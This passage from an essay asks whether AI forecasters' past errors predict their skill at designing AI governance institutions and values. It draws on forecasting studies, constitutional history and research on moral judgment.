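The separate skills were only weakly related. Correlations between consistency, discrimination between uncertainty words, and coherence (following the rules of probability and logic) ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. Mellers and colleagues then combined each person's results into a single score and measured how well it separated superforecasters from everyone else. The correlations were 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised these to 0.73 and 0.84 (0.82 in the paper's discussion). The correction divides by the square root of the reliability, which also appears in the transfer formula, and the figures imply reliabilities of roughly 0.4 and 0.5.

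Using 0.73 or 0.84 in the transfer formula as the correlation between forecasting and designing institutions would be a mistake. Superforecasters made up about half of the first sample and a fifth of the second, but only 2% of the project's forecasters each year. Including so many people from one extreme inflates a correlation. The groups also differed in other ways. Ordinary forecasters had worked alone without training in probability, and the students were on average 17 years younger than the forecasters and had no degrees. The average correlation of 0.20 between separate skills is a more cautious guide. If each measure had a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.4, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

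*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of events. That is a correlation of about 0.87, compared with the 0.65 correlation between two years in the Good Judgment Project, which explains 42% of the variance. Raw scores contain much luck that no test could predict, so the 75% presumably refers to accuracy over many questions or to an estimate with the luck removed. People in the top fifth on the test forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Forecasters who were more sensitive to base rates (how common something is in general) or better at the kind of reasoning the mammogram problem requires were also more accurate, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

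The test includes real forecasting questions, so its results partly show that people who forecast well on some questions also forecast well on others. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, published in Telling the Future, a participant in the Good Judgment Project described an earlier version that explained a little over 60% of the variation. Its thinking tasks alone explained about 40%. It was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, which is relevant because the critics only need to identify people with poor judgment. But a designer would have to take the test, since old essays and blog posts can't replace it. According to the same article, it takes something like a hundred questions to distinguish consistent accuracy from a few lucky guesses.

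### Is overconfidence a trait?

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. People can overestimate how well they did, overrate themselves compared with others, or be too sure that a belief is right. The last, called overprecision, is the closest to what critics accuse Yudkowsky of. Binnendyk and Pennycook wrote in *Individual differences in overconfidence* (2024) that it was still unclear whether overconfidence is a general trait or depends mainly on the topic.

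Later research has strengthened the case that overconfidence is a trait. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) compared the same people across subjects, over time and in all three forms of overconfidence. They acknowledge that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but when they analysed many measures together, they found a stable common core that correlated with traits such as narcissism and with how open-minded people's thinking was. One bold answer may reflect this core only weakly, while fifty reveal it clearly, and critics of a designer usually have only a few to judge from.

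Overconfidence is the gap between how well people think they have done and how well they actually did, so someone who is bad at two tasks can look overconfident on both merely because they are bad at them. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, a study of 942 American adults, dealt with this problem by using tasks on which performance was supposed to be random. Two research teams that disagreed about whether overconfidence is a trait chose the tests together and registered their predictions before collecting data. People who expected to do well on one of these tasks also tended to expect to do well on others, when they had little reason to expect it on any. This result favoured the idea, but the teams concluded only that overconfidence "might be a trait".

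*Heritability of different measures of overconfidence* (Tymula, 2025), a study of 1,120 twins, estimated that genes account for about 19% of the differences in how much people overestimate themselves and 17% of the differences in how much they overrate themselves relative to others. Most of the rest came from circumstances particular to the individual, a category that in twin studies usually includes measurement error. The result doesn't support the idea that people are simply born overconfident, though it doesn't show how easily an adult can change.

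Forecasting studies link overconfidence weakly to lower accuracy. In two tournament samples that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, people who were overconfident on a political quiz later made slightly worse forecasts, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.14. Quiz scores predicted accuracy about as weakly. Among Tetlock's political experts, there was a stronger correlation (0.33) between overconfidence and being well known and sought after. Thinkers who become famous for bold claims about AI may have been selected for overconfidence in a similar way, since modest forecasts attract fewer readers.

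Tetlock also described a way of thinking that would carry an error from one field into another. He called some experts hedgehogs, after the saying that the hedgehog knows one big thing, and as Kokotajlo quotes him, they "aggressively extend the explanatory reach of that one big thing into new domains". A person who thinks minds, markets and constitutions are all optimisation problems could make the same mistake about each. Foxes, by contrast, know many small things and distrust grand schemes. In Tetlock's study, the correlation between this difference and calibration had a magnitude of 0.35. Among Good Judgment volunteers, answers to a similar question had a correlation of only 0.09 with accuracy, so it would be unwise to dismiss a designer for sounding like a hedgehog.

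### Intuition needs feedback

Some people are very well calibrated in their own line of work. Mellers and colleagues mention weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers. They cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), who explain that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback and many chances to learn from it. A weather forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can repeat this hundreds of times a year.

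This kind of skill depends on the field where someone learned it. We wouldn't expect a bookmaker's skill at judging horses to help him design a central bank. Even formal training doesn't always carry over to a closely related task. For example, Mellers and colleagues cite research in which statisticians neglected base rates.

Neither AGI forecasting nor settlement design gives this kind of feedback. Someone who forecasts the date of AGI gets one result, perhaps after decades, and someone who designs a permanent settlement may get none until it is too late to use it. Near-term questions about AI give better feedback, because a forecaster can make dozens of predictions about next year's test results and check them all. Good scores on those predictions would be evidence of skill with AI benchmarks, and perhaps of good calibration in general, but making them would not train anyone's intuitions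 about how a world government might go wrong.

This weakens the case against the designers in one respect. If a trained surgeon operates badly, we learn something about that surgeon, because other surgeons with the same training do better. We learn less about someone who misjudges when a technology that has never existed will arrive, because nobody else has trained intuitions about it either. But the lack of feedback does not excuse stating the forecast with great confidence, since forecasters can know they have had none and should be less sure because of it.

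### What the studies leave out

The tournament questions were much easier to score than anything in an AI settlement. Most were about events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%, a range that excludes 99% forecasts of doom. In Tetlock's earlier study, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* still leaves open how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years, and a lasting settlement would have to work for far longer than that.

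The questions also had agreed answers. Everyone could find out, for example, whether North Korea had launched a missile by September. A question such as "Would this council have abused its power under a different chairman?" has no resolution date, and observers could argue about it indefinitely.

The Good Judgment volunteers were also an unusual group, since 83% were male, 74% were American, and they had chosen to spend their free time on forecasting. Between 47% and 69% of the invited forecasters in each group replied to the surveys by Mellers and colleagues. Correlations with intelligence are smaller in a sample where everyone is fairly clever and interested than in the general public. AI researchers who draw up plans for the world are an even narrower group, so results from volunteers may not describe them well.

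No published study scores the same people on AI forecasts and on the quality of institutions they have designed. Research on social scientists' forecasts covers only part of institutional design. Measuring the correlation directly would require perhaps a few hundred people, a long list of resolved AI forecasts from each, and many institutions they had designed under comparable conditions. Small cases might be feasible, such as rules for online communities that run for a year. Until then, the correlation in the transfer formula is a guess, and the evidence can't rule out either a critic's choice of 0.7 or a defender's choice of 0.1.

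### Overconfidence is likelier to carry over than inaccuracy

Someone who underestimated how much data a learning program needs may still understand courts and elections, whereas overconfidence concerns how people treat their own reasoning on any subject. There is also weak numerical evidence that overconfidence is more likely to carry over. In Tetlock's comparison of specialists inside and outside their fields, calibration carried over slightly better than discrimination (0.39 against 0.31), as it did between short-term and long-term questions (0.53 against 0.44). These gaps are small, and calibration may have been easier to measure reliably. The study of random tasks is more persuasive, because people's confidence carried over from task to task with no skill to justify it. However, the Good Judgment results show that general accuracy carries over as well, at least between questions about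 world politics.

A reasonable guess is that the correlation is near the middle row of the table for overconfidence, and lower for plain inaccuracy. If so, someone with a badly overconfident record on AI is more likely than not to be overconfident about institutions too, but many such people will not be. An overconfident designer should be less likely to include a procedure for amending the plan, an expiry date, or a fallback in case the AI systems do not behave as expected. Reviewers can check drafts for those clauses without first deciding how much the nanotechnology forecast should count.

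Overconfidence also seems easier to correct than a lack of skill. In the Good Judgment Project, less than an hour of training on base rates, averaging different estimates and common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The benefit appeared in all four years of the tournament. Forecasters who revised their probabilities often and in small steps also tended to be more accurate than those who made large jumps. If a designer has spent the past five years publishing probabilities, revising them gradually and reporting the misses, that record is better evidence of their present judgment than anything they wrote in 1999.

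## How much of designing institutions is prediction?

Defenders of the designers have a good reason to expect skill at forecasting AI to correlate only weakly with skill at designing institutions. They can grant that every institution involves some guesses about the future and still argue that most of the work is knowing history and law, striking bargains, and fixing mistakes as they appear.

### What designers can use instead of forecasts

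A fire code requires alarms and exits that will help whenever a fire starts, so the people who write it don't have to predict when that will be. A treaty could likewise require an emergency meeting if any AI system passes a certain test of dangerous abilities, without naming a year or a type of program. Someone who wrongly expected superhuman AI by 2010 could have drafted that treaty as well as anyone.

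Designers of institutions also have many earlier cases to learn from, whereas people who forecast AGI have no earlier AGI. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Drafters can copy a model that works. For example, drafters elsewhere soon borrowed from Mexico's 1917 constitution, which limits presidents to a single term.

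Negotiation supplies knowledge that the drafter lacks. If twenty governments discuss a treaty, each will look for clauses that could hurt its own country. A government with few engineers will notice that it could never carry out an inspection the treaty requires, even if the drafter didn't. An overconfident drafter would have to defend the text against people with strong reasons to find its faults.

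Finally, the parties can amend what they signed. According to the legal scholars Versteeg and Zackin, many national and state constitutions rely on flexibility and detail instead of entrenching broad principles. Drafters who expect frequent revision can write for current conditions and leave later ones to their successors.

This is a strong reply to critics who treat an institution as one more forecast. It is strongest when the parties agree to the settlement and can revise it. A designer who imposes terms loses the other parties' criticism, and one who also locks them in loses the chance to amend them. Even then, a clause that names no date or architecture can depend on many predictions.

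### One clause and its predictions

Suppose a treaty includes this clause: "The council may, by a two-thirds vote, halt any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power." Fifteen states have seats, so ten votes can halt a run and six can block the halt. The clause will work only if most of the following beliefs turn out to be true.

| Belief | Kind | How it could prove false |
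|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs are the dangerous ones | Technical | Better algorithms produce a dangerous system with much less computing power |
| Members can detect a secret run | Mostly technical | A state spreads the work over many small sites, or refuses inspectors |
| The states with seats are the ones that matter | Both | A country outside the council becomes a leader in AI |
| Members judge each halt on its merits | Political | Six members vote as a bloc because of a trade dispute |
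| The losers of a vote comply | Both | A state expects to gain more from finishing the run than it would lose by defying the council |
| Members still need one another once AI has changed their power | Both | One member's AI makes it rich and secure enough to ignore the rest |

If the six beliefs are independent, someone who is 95% sure of each would put the chance that all six hold at about 74%. If the right figure for each is 80%, the chance is only 26%. The beliefs are probably positively correlated to some extent, which would raise both numbers. Still, moderate overconfidence about each belief can lead to much greater overconfidence that all six hold.

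The belief about large runs is the easiest to test with arithmetic. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A system that needs a run exactly at the limit today would need one twenty-seventh of that after three years, and the council would have no power over it. The designer could fix this by letting the council lower the limit, but then ten governments, including some whose companies would have to stop work, would have to agree to lower it in time. Like many flexible clauses, this one replaces a technical prediction with a political one. That is often worth doing, but someone still has to judge how people will act.

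Compliance depends on technology in a less obvious way. Let G be what a state gains by finishing a forbidden run, L what it loses if the others catch and punish it, and p the chance that they do. A state that cares only about these things, and keeps its gain even if caught, will comply when:

p × L > G

If p is 0.5, L is 10 and G is 3, then pL is 5, which exceeds G, so the state complies. If an advance in AI raises G to 30, the state will defy the council even if detection is certain. An expert on treaties who understands how states respond to punishment may therefore still be wrong about compliance, because G depends partly on AI. A designer who is right about AI can also misjudge compliance, for instance by wrongly assuming that the other members would be willing to punish a nuclear power.

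### How well experts predict societies

Most of the beliefs in the table are at least partly about how governments will behave. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested how well social scientists predict changes in society. It gave teams about three years of monthly data on twelve measures of American life, including support for each main party, political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next twelve months. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, forecast the next six months.

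The Collaborative compared the scientists' accuracy with that of three crude methods. One used the historical average, another extended a straight line, and the last used a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen in the past. The scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the twelve measures in the first round and on five in the second. They were more accurate than a sample of 802 members of the public on four measures and no better on the other eight.

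Politics was among the hardest subjects, even though its polling data were some of the most reliable. In the second round, the scientists' errors on polarisation were about twice as large as those of the straight line. Teams whose members had published on a topic or had experience of forecasting tournaments did slightly better. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

The forecasts covered the first year of the pandemic, and the Forecasting Collaborative accepts that social scientists might do better in normal times. This is a fair defence of social science, but it offers little reassurance to the designer of an AI settlement, who expects upheaval. A better objection is that forecasting monthly averages is a poor test of institutional judgment. A scholar who cannot predict how polarised Americans will be next April may still know that a council won't catch violations by its members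 if each member can veto inspections of itself.

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, came closer to testing that kind of knowledge. They had almost 10,000 online workers, split into 18 groups, press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. The groups' instructions differed by about one paragraph. Some offered a bonus, such as ten cents for every hundred points, while others tried to motivate people without money, such as by comparing them with their peers. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results for three groups and asked them to forecast the other 15.

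The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging five forecasts was already a large improvement over relying on one. But full professors did no better than assistant professors, and experts who had worked on the particular topic were no more accurate. Nor were those with more citations, although the experts had expected their most cited colleagues to be the most accurate. Students and online workers were worse than the experts at predicting how hard people would work, but they ranked the incentives by effectiveness equally well.

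These results favour a group over a lone designer and suggest that fame is a poor reason to choose a designer. They also make it harder for critics to propose an eminent political scientist as the obvious replacement. However, key-pressing is an easy case to predict. The workers could not form alliances, lobby for a different bonus or build a machine to press the keys, whereas states under a treaty can do the equivalent of all three. The experts also had three results to guide them, but there are no comparable results for a council that halts AI training, because nobody has yet run one.

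Copying a working model doesn't remove the need for such predictions, because somebody has to judge whether it will work in the new setting. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) asked experts to predict how well results would hold up when an experiment was changed. The results were more stable across groups of people than the experts expected, so copying may sometimes be safer than specialists think. But the results differed considerably when the researchers changed the task, as designers do when they borrow a nuclear inspectorate's rules to govern AI. The results differed mainly because the new task produced noisier ones, and the experts' forecasts were not very informative overall.

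Brazil's drafters chose a poor model for their 1934 constitution when they based it on that of Germany's Weimar Republic, which had collapsed the year before. The new constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from standing for re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937.

### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are the nearest thing to a large sample of lasting settlements, and most do not last. According to Elkins and colleagues, the average lifespan since 1789 is 17 years. About half have gone by the age of 18, and only 19% reach 50. Around 7% end before their second birthday. (The three researchers' later book puts the halfway point at nineteen years.)

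How long a constitution lasts is an imperfect measure of how well it was designed. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 but remained authoritarian for most of that time, so the text may have made little difference. General Pinochet's constitution for Chile outlived his dictatorship, but with large amendments he hadn't intended. Lifespan is better evidence of the drafters' foresight. Most drafters want their work to last, and most misjudge the conditions it will meet or the people who will have to obey it.

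Elkins and colleagues explain these failures much like the inequality for the council does. Leaders break constitutional limits when they expect to gain more by breaking them than by keeping them, and wars and crises often change which option looks better. Ordinary people and officials could stop such a leader if they acted together, but each of them fears resisting alone. A written constitution helps by making clear to everyone what counts as a violation, so that each person can expect others to object at the same time. This worked in Mexico, where the one-term limit had wide support, but few Brazilians were ready to defend a three-year-old constitution against Vargas.

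Design did affect how long constitutions lasted. An estimated 70% of those that were much easier to amend than average would last fifty years, compared with 13% of those that were much harder to amend. In democracies, constitutions approved by the public, through a referendum or an elected convention, also tended to last longer. These findings support the defenders, since they suggest that designers can prepare for events they cannot foresee.

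But the comparison has two weaknesses. Countries that agree on an easy amendment procedure may be calmer to begin with, and the researchers could control only for the causes they measured. A constitution that is easy to amend can also survive while losing the limits it set. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia used amendments to lift their own term limits, and each country kept its constitution. An AI council could survive the same way, by raising its limit on computing power whenever a powerful member wanted a larger training run.

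The US constitution, the most famous success, doesn't fit the pattern. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who was still smoking at 118 and died at 122. By their model, it should have ended long ago because it is inflexible, short on detail and the work of a narrow group. Two of the same researchers add, in a later study reported in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), that the men who adopted it had ignored their mandate. The oldest national constitution still in force therefore breaks most of the rules that the research supports. Those rules are still worth considering because they describe averages, but even the best statistical model gives little assurance to someone designing a single institution.

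### The American framers and political parties

The men who wrote the US constitution in 1787 knew more about history, law and bargaining than most designers of institutions, but they based their method of choosing a president on a forecast that proved wrong within ten years.

Each state would appoint electors, and each elector would vote for two people without saying which he preferred as president. The person with the most votes would become president if a majority of electors had named him, and the runner-up would become vice-president. If nobody had a majority, the House of Representatives would choose from the top five, with one vote for each state. In *The Constitution, the Presidency, and Partisan Democracy*, Wilentz explains that the framers expected the electors to be independent, public-spirited men. They thought that after George Washington, many worthy candidates would divide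 the vote and the House would often have to decide.

This system made sense only in a country without organised parties. Ackerman and Fontana (2004), in *Thomas Jefferson Counts Himself into the Presidency*, point out that nothing like modern party competition had existed anywhere. The writers the framers had studied, from Aristotle to Machiavelli, treated parties as factions that destroyed republics. James Madison hoped that a country of continental size would have too many small factions for any large party to form. The framers used the best historical evidence they had, but it misled them because their situation was new.

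Parties began to form in Washington's first term, and in 1796 they upset the plan. The Federalists meant to elect John Adams as president and Thomas Pinckney as vice-president, but 21 of their electors voted for somebody other than Pinckney. Thomas Jefferson, the opposing candidate, came second and became Adams's vice-president.

In 1800 the opposite problem arose. If every elector in a party voted for the same two people, those two would tie, so at least one elector had to vote for someone else. The Federalists gave one vote to John Jay for this reason. Jefferson's party did not take this precaution, and he and Aaron Burr, his intended vice-president, received 73 votes each. The better a party organised itself, the more likely the system was to produce a tie. The House needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson, amid serious talk of armed conflict.

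Ackerman and Fontana describe another mistake in the same system, and a careful critic could have caught this one without predicting anything. The framers had made the vice-president preside over the Senate, and they let whoever held that post preside over the counting of electoral votes, even if he was a candidate. In 1801 Jefferson counted four votes from Georgia for himself and Burr without drawing attention to the state's defective certificate. Ackerman and Fontana reckon that without those votes, all five candidates would have entered the contest in the House, where the Federalists might have united behind a more attractive candidate than Burr. The framers understood this sort of conflict of interest, since they had the chief justice preside when the Senate tried a president. But they failed to apply the principle to the electoral plan, on which the convention had spent about two days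 near the end of a long summer.

The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, fixed the fault that had caused the tie by having electors vote separately for president and vice-president. A congressman had proposed this change soon after the election of 1796, and others tried again in 1798 and 1799, but Congress did not act. In 1802 the amendment passed the House but fell just short in the Senate. It succeeded after Jefferson's party had won more seats, and Federalists complained that it would prevent them from ever winning the vice-presidency as Jefferson had. A designer who says "they can always amend it" is therefore also predicting that the people in power will want the repair when the fault appears.

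The amendment left the vice-president in charge of the count. Al Gore presided in January 2001 over the count of the election he had just lost, and Congress did not pass a law making clear that the role is purely ceremonial until 2022. The amendment also did not restore the kind of presidency the framers had wanted. Parties allowed presidents to claim a mandate from the whole people. Commonplace's *Whose Failure* attributes to Ackerman the view that the framers had not foreseen this source of power.

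The Electoral College offers evidence for both sides of the argument about designers. The framers' worst forecast was about politics, so technical skill would not have prevented the mistake, and the institution survived it because others could change the design. But the framers' knowledge of history and law did not prevent the mistake either. The arrival of organised parties changed how every elector behaved, and advanced AI could change how states behave at least as much.

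### Planning for people nobody can predict

Some of the best-known critics of social planning have argued that this sort of failure is normal. *Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* describes the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between simple and complex phenomena. In a simple system, such as some in physics, a scientist who knows the starting position can predict the result. This isn't possible for a society, because too many people affect one another in too many ways. Hayek thought we could understand the general principles by which order forms in a complex system, and perhaps predict the range of likely outcomes, but not the precise result.

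Karl Popper had similar doubts, which led him to recommend "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Reformers using this approach make limited changes, look for unwelcome effects and correct them. He contrasted it with utopian engineering, which remakes a whole society according to a plan. A utopian planner changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result, and people who complain look like enemies of the plan.

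The political scientist James C. Scott gives one example in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). German foresters replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, usually spruce, to make the timber easy to count and harvest. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did much worse because the forest had lost the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy. Scott argued that such schemes became disasters when a state had great confidence in its experts, was ready to use force and ruled people too weak to resist. They failed partly because planners ignored practical local knowledge.

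Scott's conditions fit an imposed AI settlement uncomfortably well, particularly one that an AI system enforces. They fit the council much less well, since its members could resist and would bring their own knowledge. Hayek's argument also allows for institutions like the council. He designed a constitution himself, with a legislative chamber whose members would be elected once, at about 45, for fifteen years. He objected to planners who prescribe results, whereas a rule that lets ten states stop a training run prescribes a procedure and leaves open what the economy should look like afterwards.

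Deliberate design has sometimes worked. The constitutions of the United States, Norway (1814), the Netherlands (1815) and Belgium (1831) have lasted for well over 150 years. Japan's constitution, adopted under American occupation in 1946, has outlived most of those that other countries freely agreed at the time. But anyone who relies on these examples is picking from 792 cases, much as a critic might pick three misses from a hundred forecasts. The examples prove that a designed institution can last, without showing that its designers could have known it would. Several also survived because later courts and legislatures adapted them, which is closer to Popper's method than to a plan that was right from the start.

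Hayek, Popper and Scott therefore give good reason to doubt detailed plans for a whole society, especially when the planners intend to enforce them against resistance. Their arguments are much weaker against a limited institution whose members can see how it works and change it.

### Dependent on technical judgment, and hard for everyone

Judgment about AI institutions depends partly on technical judgment. Someone who thinks AGI needs little computing power will choose the wrong members for the council and set the wrong limit. But a constitutional lawyer who has never thought about computing power could make the same errors. The political parts of the task also look difficult for almost anyone, and even a good AI forecaster could wrongly assume that six quarrelling governments will vote on the merits.

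That difficulty weakens the inference from a designer's bad record. The transfer formula estimates skill, but results also depend on luck. The designer in the earlier example had an expected skill at designing institutions of 0.42 standard deviations below average. If skill accounts for only 10% of the variation in how institutions turn out, which is a guess, that designer's institutions should do about 0.13 standard deviations below average (0.42 × √0.1), a difference that few people would notice. In the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, accuracy in the first round correlated modestly with accuracy in the second on most measures, but only one of the first round's top teams was among the winners of the second.

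This weakens the case for excluding a particular designer, because replacing that person would not improve the expected result by much. It also weakens the case for letting a designer act alone. The defenders' best argument was that designers can make up for poor foresight by listening to the parties and letting them amend the terms. Someone who helps to draft the council's rules can do both, so a bad record on AI is only a modest handicap. But a designer who imposed the same rules and forbade changes would have to get the political predictions right unaided, and hardly anyone in any field has a good enough record for that.

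## Do errors about technology bear on judgments about values?

Someone who is wrong about neural networks can still be right that no group should rule forever. In 2005 Yudkowsky still thought that a few brilliant people might be able to build AGI. If someone with that belief also thought that nobody may own another person, their mistake about AGI would give us no reason to doubt their judgment about slavery. The case against slavery depends on what slavery does to people, so it would be just as strong if AGI needed very little computing power.

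Technical and moral judgments are harder to separate in an actual settlement, because many moral clauses depend on factual claims. Suppose a charter gives legal rights to some AI systems. The drafters may reason that anything able to suffer deserves protection, and that systems of a certain design can suffer. Drafters who misunderstand how those systems work could easily be wrong about the second claim, and the charter would then protect the wrong systems even though its moral aim was good. A critic could challenge the clause on technical grounds without disputing the drafters' values.

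### Nobody can score a value judgment like a forecast

A forecast that an AI will win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 can be checked when that date comes, but no event would settle whether a charter was right to rank the freedom of living people above the number of happy people in the future. Even if everyone living under the charter five centuries later approved of it, their approval would be weak evidence, because they would have grown up with the values it taught.

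Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, discussed this problem with Pierson and Gibert in *Are there moral experts?*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. She said we can check a weather app by going outside to see whether it is raining, and judge a cobbler by whether the shoes are comfortable and last a long time. But we have no independent way to check whether Peter Singer, who judges actions by their consequences, is right more often than Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant. We have to use our own moral judgment. Pierson pointed out that people with poor moral judgment will therefore tend to pick experts who share it, whereas somebody with a terrible sense of direction can still tell who gets to the right place.

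McGrath thinks ethics differs from other fields only in degree here. Unrest may be a sign that a society is unjust, and if you have often ended up agreeing with a friend after arguing with her, you have some reason to trust her in the next dispute. McGrath also accepts that utilitarians deserve some credit if they were early supporters of several causes, as Bentham was of better treatment for animals and Mill of women's rights, though she would want to compare them with other schools. But we still need our present moral views to interpret most of this evidence, and collecting it takes far too long for anyone who has to choose the designers of an AI settlement.

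Failed technical forecasts may not be evidence about values. If people with good values and people with bad values are equally likely to misjudge when AGI will arrive, each miss has a likelihood ratio of one and doesn't change the odds that the forecaster has good values. Critics then couldn't use the nanotechnology forecast to argue that Yudkowsky has bad values, but the absence of evidence wouldn't give his defenders a reason to trust him with everyone's future either. Both sides would need other grounds, such as how a designer has used any power they have already had.

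The technical record does matter for one kind of moral trust. McGrath notes that we sometimes accept another person's moral opinion because they know facts we don't, as students might accept a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst. In what she calls pure moral deference, we have all the same facts and accept the other person's opinion because we think their moral judgment is better. If AI researchers said it would be wrong to switch off a certain system, most people who believed them would be relying on the researchers' knowledge of the system. A poor technical record weakens that reason for believing them. It has no direct bearing on whether the researchers have better moral judgment than other people, which would need separate evidence.

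### One habit of reasoning could affect both

Failed forecasts would be evidence about moral judgment if the same fault caused errors in both. One plausible fault is failing to notice when a long argument is weaker than it feels.

One argument for imposing a settlement starts from the claim that the future could contain trillions of people, and that extinction would prevent all their lives. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would therefore be worth more than the interests of everyone alive today. One company could reduce the risk by seizing control of the world, so it should. The early steps sound reasonable, but a cautious reader will take the conclusion as a sign that the reasoning contains a mistake. Someone who once reasoned from nanotechnology to a virtually certain disaster might accept this argument's conclusion too. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays about how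 good the future could be, MacAskill (2025) worries that abstract arguments like his own may lead people astray. He does not ask readers to abandon common sense when such arguments recommend something that seems harmful.

McGrath's working hypothesis, quoted in Phillips's (2020) review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, is that people can gain moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, and can fail to gain it for all the same reasons. If she is right, overconfidence should impair moral judgment too, but her claim is a hypothesis rather than a measurement.

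A wrong conclusion in ethics can seem outrageous in a way that a wrong forecast often does not. Most people find the idea that a company should seize the world outrageous, so they recheck the reasoning behind it. Nanotechnology by 2010 would not have seemed outrageous to a young enthusiast, so someone could forecast dates carelessly and still reason carefully about power. On the other hand, forecasters eventually learn that they were wrong, as Yudkowsky did when 2010 came without the nanotechnology. People who reason badly about values may never find out, so they can keep making the same mistakes for life.

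### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral puzzles in different orders. The order changed judgments by similar amounts in all three groups. This is some evidence that practice with arguments does not protect people from moral error, because philosophers should be among the best protected if it did.

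Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In Switch, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, someone saves the five by shoving a person into the boxcar's path (Push) or dropping a person into it through a trapdoor (Drop). Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case.

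| Share who gave both cases the same rating | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

People who had just rated Push or Drop judged Switch more harshly, although nothing about Switch had changed. The order influenced philosophers about as much as everyone else, and neither the delay nor familiarity with the puzzles made a detectable difference. The table shows a larger shift among ethics professors, but there were only 99 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

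The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster that, in one version, would otherwise kill 800 people. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

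These results count against having professional ethicists replace the designers in writing the moral part of a settlement. They also give some support to defenders of the failed forecasters. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers. If philosophers are better at those problems but no steadier in their moral judgments, the two abilities are at least partly separate, and a person could be poor at such problems without being unusually poor at moral judgment.

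The experiments tested whether judgments were stable, not whether they were right. They may also be a poor guide to how people write charters, which consist largely of general principles. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, which in these cases implies that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that other researchers have since confirmed the order effects on philosophers' judgments of particular cases. But *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the wider research, finds some evidence that irrelevant factors influence moral judgments, but not strong evidence,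 because the data are limited and the methods have problems.

### Every society has been wrong about something

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that we are probably committing terrible wrongs that many of us sincerely think are right. Almost every society has done this, and we have no good reason to believe ours is the first exception. The Romans, for example, considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people.

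Williams's second argument is probabilistic. Suppose that for each of 15 practices, such as how we treat prisoners or how little we give to the world's poor, we are 95% sure that it is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 46%. Williams thinks even this is too optimistic, since the full list would be longer and many people should be less than 95% sure about some items. But errors may have a common cause, which would improve the odds of having made none. For example, a society might neglect both animals and future people because neither can vote.

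The objection that we call the Romans wrong only because we judge them by modern values does little to weaken the historical argument, because either the self-satisfied Romans were gravely wrong about slavery or we are. Readers who think there are no moral facts to be wrong about can reject the whole argument, but Williams says he is writing for people who think there are.

The argument applies to everyone, whatever their forecasting record. A researcher who has made several bad forecasts about AI, a well-calibrated colleague and a constitutional lawyer probably share most of their society's blind spots. None of them should make today's values permanent, and Williams recommends laws that later generations can easily change. In 1861 the US Congress passed an amendment that would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but too few states ratified it for it to take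 effect.

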